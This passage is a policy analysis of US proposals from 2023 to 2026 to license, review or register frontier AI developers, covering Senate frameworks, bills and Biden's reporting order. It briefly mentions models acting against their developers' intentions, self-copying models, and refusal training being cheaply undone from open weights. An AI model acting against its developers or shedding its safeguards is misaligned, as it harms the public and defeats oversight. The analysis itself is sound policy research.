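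Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, explained that only dominant platforms would need the license, with dominance based on monthly users and annual sales. Platforms would include social networks, online shops and services that answer user queries with large amounts of information, a category Lenhart thought would probably include chatbots. Every year, the company's chief executive, finance chief and information chief would jointly certify that it was following the law. A new Office of Licensing could revoke the license for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that had harmed people and that the company had done nothing to correct.

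S. 2597 would use the threat of losing a license to make companies that already operate obey rules on competition, privacy, content moderation and national security. No official would test their products before release. The new commission could also fine a company up to 15 percent of its parent's annual revenue, bar it from federal contracts for three to seven years, and make its chief executive personally liable for damages.

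Of the 2023 proposals, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act comes closest to bank supervision. It would give the largest firms extra duties and create a permanent supervisor with the power to issue subpoenas and order a company to stop a practice. But the supervisor would mostly look for harms associated with social media, and Lenhart noted that the bill did not even require platforms to disclose their training data. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced and took no later action (LegiScan, *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, 2023).

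### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

At the May hearing, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri doubted that a new agency would help, because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. In September, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the subcommittee, released a short framework for legislation that included both a licensing body and a right to sue.

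The framework, published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, would cover companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would share enforcement with other authorities, possibly including state attorneys general. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

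The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a sophisticated model but set no compute threshold or other minimum. As training became more efficient, a rule covering every model as good as GPT-4 would have reached many small developers within a few years. The second category, which included facial recognition models, was not limited to large companies, since these models cost far less to train than frontier models.

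The framework also sets no standard for refusing an application, no deadline for deciding one, no grounds for withdrawing a license, and no procedure for appeals. It does not specify whether a company needs permission to train a model or only to release it. It calls for companies to "register" in one sentence and refers to "licensing requirements" in the next.

In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), a favorable review, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy asked for specific criteria for which systems need a license, adjusted as training becomes more efficient. It also suggested a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those that forecast demand or detect fraud. CSET argued that Congress would have to define safety, responsibility and harm before anyone could license AI developers properly.

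The three proposals would have covered strikingly different companies. In this table, "Yes" means that the company would probably have needed a license.

| Invented company | Altman's proposal | Graham–Warren bill | Blumenthal–Hawley framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company with a frontier model and hundreds of millions of users | Yes | Yes, if its sales were high enough | Yes |
| Lab that trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house | Yes | No | Yes |
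| Startup that sells facial recognition to police | No | No | Yes |
| Giant online shop with no AI models of its own | No | Yes | No |

CSET noted news reports that the framework would become the basis of a bill. The framework never became a licensing statute, and the advanced AI bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 relies on mandatory testing.

### Whether a license protects incumbents

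Critics of licensing could reasonably ask why leading AI companies supported it. Altman ran OpenAI, which had the most famous model in the world, and the president of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, praised the Blumenthal–Hawley framework as "a strong and positive step". Marcus said for the record that he found Altman's fears sincere, but he warned the senators that regulation might achieve nothing while imposing burdens only big companies could carry. When Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey worried about the concentration of the industry, Altman saw some advantage in having few companies at the frontier, because there would be fewer to watch.

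Supporters of licensing usually reply that a license would apply only above a high threshold. Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, not on startups or independent researchers. Anderljung and colleagues add that governments could subsidize compliance for smaller organizations and should be able to intervene against abuses of market dominance.

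This answers the objection for companies far from the frontier, but less well for a company about to reach it. If the testing, audits and paperwork for a license cost $10 million, they would add only about 7 percent to the $140 million estimated earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, so a company that can afford the run can probably afford the license. Delay would hurt a newcomer more, because an established developer can keep selling its last model while the agency reviews the next one, but a newcomer with a single model has nothing to sell. Altman testified that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before its release. A government review that ran alongside such tests might add little delay, while a six-month review that began after them would roughly double the wait. A statutory deadline for reviews would reduce the advantage to incumbents, but the framework did not include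 one.

The Graham–Warren bill mostly avoids the problem because a company would need a license only after becoming dominant. But a small company with a dangerous product would not need one. Lenhart describes this as a choice between tiers based on size and tiers based on risk, and says she has not decided whether she favors licensing at all.

### Open release of model weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot monitor what people do with the copies or take them back. A license that requires monitoring and that an agency can revoke therefore makes little sense for such a model. The agency would have to decide once, before publication, and a cautious agency would often refuse.

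Anderljung and colleagues accept much of this. They regard open release as an important public good that lowers costs and lets academics study large models, but they compare frontier models to newly discovered security flaws, which researchers keep quiet until the affected company can fix them. They point out that informal limits on access do not work for long. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them online in breach of the terms.

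Altman again pointed to the threshold, saying he did not want to stop open-source work on less capable models. But with a threshold alone, someone could download an open model trained just below it and continue the training past it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest minimal requirements for open models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less computing than the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, those requirements would reach down to 10^25 or even 10^24 and affect many more developers. A license would probably have ended open release at the frontier and complicated it for models some way below. Whether licensing is worth that loss depends on how dangerous the models are, which nobody could measure well in 2023.

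### Whether the government has the skill

Blumenthal himself raised this objection four months before he published the framework. Drawing on his 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, he told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. Smith agreed that expertise in machine learning was concentrated in industry and universities. He thought a licensing body might go in the Commerce Department, because it was already taking on AI testing and reports from developers, or in the Energy Department, because of its national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets.

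Good recruitment could close some of the gap and independent auditors could close more, but neither would have provided an agreed test. Anderljung and colleagues describe the tests for dangerous capabilities in 2023 as largely qualitative and custom-made. Without a pass mark, an official would either defer to the company, making the license a formality, or rely on instinct, inviting a lawsuit like MetLife's.

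Anderljung and colleagues reasonably think that the power to oversee development would itself show regulators how the technology was changing. But an agency can learn a good deal from registration and reports without the power to refuse licenses, so this is a better argument for starting with those than for licensing.

### Free speech and the powers of agencies

A prior restraint is a government rule or order that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints. If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring a license to release one is a prior restraint.

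The closest precedent is a case about Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote and could not publish without a license under federal export rules. A federal district court held in 1996 that his software was speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, read the appeal decision as not extending First Amendment protection to object code, the machine instructions that people do not normally read. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question remains open. By analogy, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

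Even if courts protected the release of weights, Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme to survive as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow under certain conditions. They think the government would find it much harder to classify AI research, because it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI development, and a developer's lawyers would surely be less confident. Mark and Scher also stress that specific rules are more likely to survive than vague ones, which would have been a problem for a license that depended on the word "sophisticated".

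The objection about agency power rests on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency may not settle a matter of great economic and political importance unless Congress has clearly authorized it. The doctrine would probably stop the Commerce Department from creating a license under an existing statute, but Congress could still enact one, as the 2023 proposals called for. Drafting such a law would still be harder, because supporters wanted the agency to be free to revise its tests as the technology changed, and broad discretion gives companies more to challenge.

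A company that lost its license would also have a claim to fair procedure. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify which procedural protections a developer has and when they begin. Under the Graham–Warren bill, for example, the commission would have to give a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before penalizing it. The company could ask for a rehearing within 30 days and would then have 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The commission's order would stay in force in the meantime unless the commission or the court suspended it. Mark and Scher worry less about such appeals than about the time an agency needs to write its rules, which they consider a bigger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment.

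## The 2024 Senate framework, the bipartisan roadmap and the retreat from licensing

In April 2024 four senators proposed a federal license for releasing frontier models, in much more detail than Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had seven months earlier. A month later the Senate's leaders published a plan for AI legislation that did not include a license. By December the four senators had written a bill that would let the government block a model but no longer required companies to get permission first.

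### The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework

The sponsors were Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. On April 16 they sent their framework to the group of senators preparing the leadership's plan. Their covering letter, in King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), asked that any AI law guard against four extreme risks: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. They left disinformation, bias, privacy and jobs to other proposals.

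Much of the letter is evidence that AI might help people build such weapons. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had told a Senate committee in September 2023 that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The senators also cited a study in which testers got a language model to explain how to build a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material. They conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of this online, but they worried about a single tool that would collect the information and explain it to someone without training. They presented this risk as a forecast, which it mostly was in April 2024.

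The two-page framework would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the figure in President Biden's executive order on AI, if they were also either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A protein-design model above that threshold would therefore have qualified even if it could not hold a conversation. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, mistakenly labels its copy, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), as "enacted".

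The senators wanted oversight at three stages. At the hardware stage, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases and check who their customers were, particularly foreign ones. Officials might then have learned of a training run from a cloud provider's reports even if the developer hid it.

At the development stage, a company would notify the oversight body before it started training. It would build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or leaks of the model, and it might have to report on both. It would not need permission to train, as it would under the procedure that Smith described for RAND.

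A developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a license before deploying a model. The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. The license would have tiers. Developers could publish the weights of a low-risk model, but might have to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limit its public use.

The 2024 framework fixed several faults in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. It set a compute threshold and specified which stage needed a license. Officials could not have refused a license on the grounds that a model was biased or might put people out of work. The tiers also gave open-source developers a legal way to publish, which a simple yes-or-no license tends to deny them. But the framework did not define "sufficient", and it had no deadline for decisions, no appeals process and no penalties. Because the license was tied to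 release, it would not have covered models that a lab kept in-house, though the lab would still have had to notify the government and protect the weights.

They also left open who would run the system. One option was a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. The others were the Commerce Department and the Energy Department, both of which Smith had suggested, and a new agency. Whichever Congress chose would need weapons specialists, perhaps on loan from other agencies, as well as skilled AI engineers.

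The sponsors invited comments until May 17, according to Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. That day, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) sent Romney's office a friendly letter with a serious objection. The framework's four risks all involve people misusing a model, but MIRI also feared models that act against their developers' intentions, which could cause a catastrophe even when the user means well. It wanted developers to test for this during training, since such a model might do harm before its release.

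MIRI expected the compute threshold to need lowering over time, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in April 2024 would take about 6 × 10^24 by December 2026, far below the threshold. MIRI also wanted outside audits, and it pointed out that anyone who holds a model's weights can quickly and cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. An examiner would therefore have to judge a model seeking the open tier of the license as if it had no such training, and fewer models would pass.

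### The Young–Cantwell plan

By April 18, two days after the four senators published their framework, Politico had reported that Senators Todd Young of Indiana and Maria Cantwell of Washington also intended to introduce a licensing bill. Their bill would license the deployment of advanced models, according to IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for 'advanced' AI systems* (2024), a news item from an association of privacy professionals. Young belonged to the leadership's AI group and Cantwell chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, so their bill would have had better prospects than most.

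The bill they introduced that same day, the Future of AI Innovation Act, relied on voluntary standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*, the bill would authorize the AI Safety Institute, a new testing body in the Commerce Department, to promote those standards. It is unclear whether Politico had described a separate plan that the senators then dropped or an early draft of this bill.

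More than 45 technology organizations urged the Senate Commerce Committee to pass the voluntary bill, according to the committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. The Center for AI Policy, which had praised the Blumenthal–Hawley license, also welcomed the bill in *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024). The committee approved it, but it did not make it into the 2024 defense bill after pushback from Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and others, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Young and Cantwell revived it in February 2026, still without a license requirement. By then the Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Senator Todd Young (2026) described the new version as reflecting President Trump's AI Action Plan.

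### The Insight Forums and the roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, ran the Senate's AI working group with Young, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. They held and moderated nine closed-door "Insight Forums" in the fall of 2023, with more than 150 participants in all. The first forum listed 31 people. Fifteen were company executives and staff, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Many of the others were union leaders, researchers and representatives of civil rights groups. Other forums covered elections, jobs, privacy and national security, and one was devoted to AI risks.

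In January 2024, Young told an audience that the Senate would probably produce several smaller bills instead of one big one, The Washington Times (2024) reported. *Sen. Young aims for AI report by April* (Chatterjee, 2024) reports that in February Young and Rounds told the senior Republican on a major committee to expect the group's conclusions soon and to start work on bills in March or April. The 31-page roadmap came out on May 15, two days before the four senators' comment period closed.

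The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap is a list of requests to Senate committees and companies. In the section on AI risks, the group first encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". The industry had no agreed tests for dangerous capabilities, so companies could meet this request with little effort. The group then asked committees to consider a "risk regime" based on what models can do, and to use proxy measures where tests could not yet measure capabilities directly. Compute might have been one such proxy, but the group did not choose it.

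The group asked committees to work out which circumstances would justify mandatory testing before release. The four senators had sent the group a framework a month earlier that answered this question with a threshold and a list of four dangers, but the group did not mention it. The group also asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy.

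Some of the national security requests went further. The group wanted a way to decide when the government should put export controls on powerful AI systems. It also asked committees to develop a test for when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons information. A classified model would face much tighter limits than a licensed one.

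The group was much more specific about money. It wanted Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense as soon as possible, with emergency funding to close the gap. FedScoop traced the figure to the 2021 recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which predate ChatGPT. The money would go to research, chips, prize competitions, shared computing for academics and the AI Safety Institute, among other things, but the group gave no separate figure for the institute.

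| Question | Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework, April 2024 | Working group's roadmap, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear | The same, with radiological weapons and artificial general intelligence, among many other subjects |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, and general-purpose or intended for a dangerous field | No threshold; a preference for judging capabilities |
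| Hardware | Sellers and cloud companies report large customers and check them | Committees examine whether high-end chips could have built-in security mechanisms |
| Training | Developers notify an overseer, add safeguards and secure the model | No duty; committees support better tests and security standards |
| Release | Evaluation and a tiered license | Companies withhold systems that fail industry standards; committees study when to require tests |
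| Open weights | Allowed for low-risk models | Committees study the effects |
| Overseer | One of four named options | None; committees consider a center for sharing information about risks |
| Spending | No figure | At least $32 billion a year outside defense |
| Penalties | None specified | None |

### Reactions to the roadmap

Few people outside industry liked the roadmap. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected statements from more than a dozen organizations. IBM's chief executive promised to help carry it out. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that it did not call for a "one-size-fits-all federal agency". Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought Congress was learning from Europe's mistakes.

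Some opponents of heavy regulation also had complaints. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, approved of the spending on talent but attacked the ideas of AI export controls and secrecy rules like those for nuclear weapons. He thought both ideas came from "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

Civil rights and consumer groups were much angrier, mostly about discrimination, surveillance and corporate power. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic". Their complaint has some support, since about half the participants in the first forum came from companies, but the senators also heard from many critics and did little with what they said. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who attended one of the forums,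 wanted Congress to act on the risks it had now acknowledged.

Only a few of these groups asked for anything like a license. Kak and West wanted companies to show that products were safe before releasing them. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had long wanted an expert digital regulator, which seems closer to the commission Senator Bennet proposed than to an office that checks models for weapons risks.

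### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Romney, Reed, Moran and King, joined by Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, developed their proposal into the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which they introduced on December 19. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. The office would have consulted eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department. The bill combined two of the sponsors' four options by placing the office in Commerce and giving it an interagency element somewhat like CFIUS.

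The bill kept the 10^26 threshold and added radiological weapons to the list of risks. It also kept some oversight of hardware. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to identify their foreign customers. Owners of the largest data centers, with a peak capacity of 10^20 operations a second (equal to the hundred thousand chips in the earlier example), would have to report who they were and where the centers were.

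The sponsors changed the review before release the most. The steps, as the text in AGORA sets them out, were these:

1. The office designs an evaluation of how much a model increases the five risks. It compares the model with a baseline, meaning what a person could do without it.
2. The developer runs the evaluation itself, notifies the office that it wants to release the model, and sends in the results.
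3. The office may open a review, score the results against a standard rubric, and ask for more material. It has 90 days from the date it accepts the notice.
4. If it finds that the developer has not done enough to reduce the risks, it may prohibit release. It must notify the developer within five days of finishing the review and explain why.
5. The developer may ask for a second review, which takes up to 90 days, and may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has another 90.

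The baseline addresses the weak point in the sponsors' April letter, which is that much of the dangerous information was already online. A model that repeats a textbook would add little risk, so it should pass.

If the office and the Secretary used every day the bill allowed, a refusal, a second review and an appeal would take 280 days, plus any time the company needed between them. That is a long time for a company whose rivals may release a new model in the meantime. A developer that the office did not review faced no such delay. The bill made it a crime to release a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited, but it did not expressly forbid release during a review, a gap that regulations might have filled.

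The bill replaced the license with a veto, so an office with too few staff would let every model through instead of holding every model up. This mattered because the sponsors planned a small office, with $50 million in authorized funding, compared with the $32 billion a year the roadmap wanted for AI research. Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* summarizes the bill as providing "a presumption of approval". The bill does not contain those words, but its default has much the same effect.

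The summary also describes the evaluation as a "take-home test". The bill partly met MIRI's request in May that companies not grade their own homework, since the developer would run the test itself but a government office would grade it. The office could not have sent inspectors to watch. The bill also barred it from requiring tests for risks other than weapons and cyberattacks, so the tests would have covered a model acting against its developer's wishes only if the result was one of those. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed the bill as a major step forward, described it in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment". That overstated its protection against misalignment, meaning models with goals their developers did not intend.

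The sponsors also dropped the licensing tiers and the requirement that developers give notice before a training run. The office could only prohibit a release or do nothing. Under the April framework, the overseer could have licensed a model for hospitals and vetted laboratories if it was safe enough for them but too dangerous to publish. Under the December version, the office could only have blocked the proposed release and left the developer to come back with a narrower plan.

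The bill's definitions also had problems. It covered a model only if it was "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, that left out models that nobody outside the company could use yet, which were the kind the office would be reviewing. The bill also treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer. A startup that adjusted a large open model for its own customers might have had to evaluate it and notify the office, as OpenAI would, even though the bill's opening pages would have had Congress declare that new rules should not bar new entrants.

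Under the proposal, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Companies that broke any other part of it faced fines of up to $1 million a day. A year of fines at that rate would total $365 million, more than twice the earlier cost estimate for a training run of 10^26 operations but under 2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The Attorney General could also sue to enforce the proposal's requirements. For the largest developers, the prison term and a court order would probably have mattered more than the fine.

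The bill expired when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025, fifteen days after its introduction. The Senate had sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists no later action. Romney, who left the Senate the day the bill expired, had hoped it would give the next Congress and the incoming Trump administration a starting point.

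### Explanations for the retreat

The working group's method is part of the explanation. AI touches the work of nearly every Senate committee, and by January 2024, before the four senators had published anything, Young expected separate bills from separate committees. A licensing agency is hard to build that way, because one committee has to give it money and power that other committees may want for themselves. This would explain why the roadmap contained no agency, but not why the group would not even recommend that committees consider one.

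The groups that wanted regulation also disagreed about what to regulate. Most of the organizations that attacked the roadmap cared about biased hiring software, surveillance and the power of large companies. A license based only on weapons and cyberattack risks would not have addressed those concerns. Safety groups supported such a license, but there were few of them, and some were also willing to back the voluntary bill.

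Politico attributed the retreat from licensing mostly to lobbying. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that strict safety rules would let China overtake the United States in AI. Smaller open-source developers thought a license would shut many of them out and distrusted Altman's support for one, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). After the roadmap came out, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator stepped up their visits to Congress, Axios (2024) reported.

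The timing fits Politico's account but doesn't establish how many votes the campaign changed. Lobbyists may also have found many members ready to listen. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist at a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, told the Associated Press that on AI his side was "pushing on an open door", meaning that members wanted to learn about the technology and companies were eager to teach them (ABC News, *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*). Moran said he and his colleagues wrote their December bill after hearing from the technology industry, government and others. What they heard may help explain why the bill was milder than the framework.

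Some lawmakers had doubts that were reasonable regardless of any lobbying. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had once described himself as "freaked out" by advanced AI, told Politico that he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. The four senators had named four harms, but offered little evidence that existing models made any of them much more likely. Young said that the more people learned about the models, the more comfortable they became with the steps the government had already taken, which included the Biden order's reporting rules for large training runs. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House AI task force, told Politico in April 2024 that licenses for frontier AI were "the wrong path". He later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would license auditors but not models.

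## Registering large training runs and their developers

The largest AI developers were already reporting to the Commerce Department while senators debated licenses in 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, created the only federal reporting duty for frontier developers that has taken effect. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, New York has enacted and members of Congress have proposed a different kind of registration, in which companies report their owners and contacts instead of their training runs.

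### The duty in Biden's order

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that performed well at dangerous tasks, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons, or could easily be modified to do so. Companies had to report on such a model even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

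The companies had to report on:

- training runs under way or planned, and how they protected those runs from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the finished weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company did in response

Until the government published guidance on red-team testing, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons, software flaws and ways to exploit them, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves.

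The order left the Commerce Department to define the thresholds but set temporary ones of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Training a model at the lower threshold would cost about $140,000 at the prices assumed earlier, which a university laboratory could afford.

Anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second in a single data center. At 40 percent of its peak speed, a cluster of that size would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

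The order had no revenue or spending test, so a lab with no revenue would have had to report its large training runs even if it never released a model.

### What companies filed

On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that developers now had to share their safety test results. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that by late October companies had told the department about their red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters.

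Little else is public, because federal law keeps the answers confidential and the department's announcements did not name or count the companies. The best clue to their number is in the proposed rule that followed the survey. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds.

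Officials also noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Much of what companies could report in 2024 was therefore about runs they had planned and clusters they owned. The department did not specify whether the test results companies shared came from one or two models that had already crossed the threshold or from smaller models.

### The proposed quarterly rule

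A one-time survey goes out of date quickly. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent schedule, under which a company would have followed these steps:

1. It would email the bureau by the 15th of January, April, July or October if it was conducting a run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Large clusters would count too.
2. The bureau would send questions about training, security, ownership of the weights and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
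3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to fix them. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. Once it had nothing left to report, it would confirm that every quarter for seven quarters and could then stop.

The bureau also settled some details that the order had left open. It would count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which matters because training consists mostly of such pairs. It dropped the condition that a cluster's machines be in one data center, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading them across neighboring buildings if the connections between them were fast enough. It left biological models to a separate survey.

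Officials estimated that the work would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Keeping the material secret was the greater burden. The bureau described it as extremely sensitive and asked the public how to store it. The concern was sensible because the bureau would hold descriptions of the security at every leading AI company.

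Under the proposed schedule, a company that decided in late April to train a model and finished the run in June would not have had to report it until July 15. Even with earlier notice, the bureau could only have asked questions, because the proposal gave it no power to delay or stop a run.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War. Presidents have mostly used the Act to move government contracts to the front of a manufacturer's queue or to pay for new production capacity. Biden instead used the part that lets the president gather information, as Lawfare explained in February 2026.

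Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives the president broad power to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. This expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The section also allows inspections and sworn testimony, much like the Federal Reserve's powers over a designated financial firm, but the Biden administration sent only a questionnaire.

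The bureau argued in the proposed rule that AI safety tests belonged in a study of the defense industry because makers of military aircraft, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know, it said, how many companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them.

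Republicans in Congress objected well before that explanation appeared. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, found it inconsistent to use the Act on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production. In February 2024, 20 state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the reporting duty lacked legal authority. At a House hearing in March, Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina, a subcommittee chair, called the use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal".

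Chilson (2024), a witness at that hearing and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, made the fullest case. *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* gave three reasons why the Act could not support the order. First, the Act's purpose is to increase production of things the military needs, and a reporting duty on companies with no government contract would, if anything, discourage production. Second, making such rules is Congress's job, and Congress was then considering 78 AI bills. Third, the Act is for emergencies, and the order neither identified an emergency nor set an end date.

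The argument about emergencies seems the weakest. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted the information power with no limit to emergencies, and its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) cited the bureau's long history of surveying defense industries. The argument about Congress depends on the others, because pending bills do not cancel a power that Congress has already granted.

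Chilson's point about production is stronger. Officials usually conduct a survey of this kind to find out whether the government should pay for more capacity, and the order mentioned no shortage. A brief from the Mercatus Center similarly found that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises. Studies also normally end, so quarterly questions about safety testing with no closing date look more like supervision than research. Americans for Prosperity's *Defense Production Act* (2024) announced that the group's foundation had filed a comment asking the bureau to withdraw the rule.

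No court settled the dispute. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The survey had gone out less than a year earlier, and the quarterly rule was still a proposal. Trump could end the duty with a signature because Congress had never written it into law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order as similar to those in Biden's, but oversight under the 2026 order is voluntary. A president who wanted to restore the duty would also need Congress to keep renewing the Defense Production Act. When Lawfare wrote about the act, its latest extension ran only through September 2026.

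### Registering the company

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would make registration a statutory requirement. Under section 4(k) of the House text, a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The March 2026 amendment that replaced New York's original *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same words.

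Under both texts, the developer gives its name, every name it does business under, its addresses, its owners and three people to contact. The texts differ mainly in their financial provisions.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) | New York's amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Filed with | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First filing | One year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer becomes large, whichever is later | January 1, 2027, with no grace period for developers that become large afterwards |
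| Renewal | Every year | Every two years |
| Early renewal | When a model changes owners or the information changes materially | Same |
| Fee covers | Cost of the registration system | Cost of administering the whole law |
| Fine for not filing | $10,000 a day, which federal or participating state attorneys general may sue to collect | $1,000 a day, which the office may impose after a hearing |

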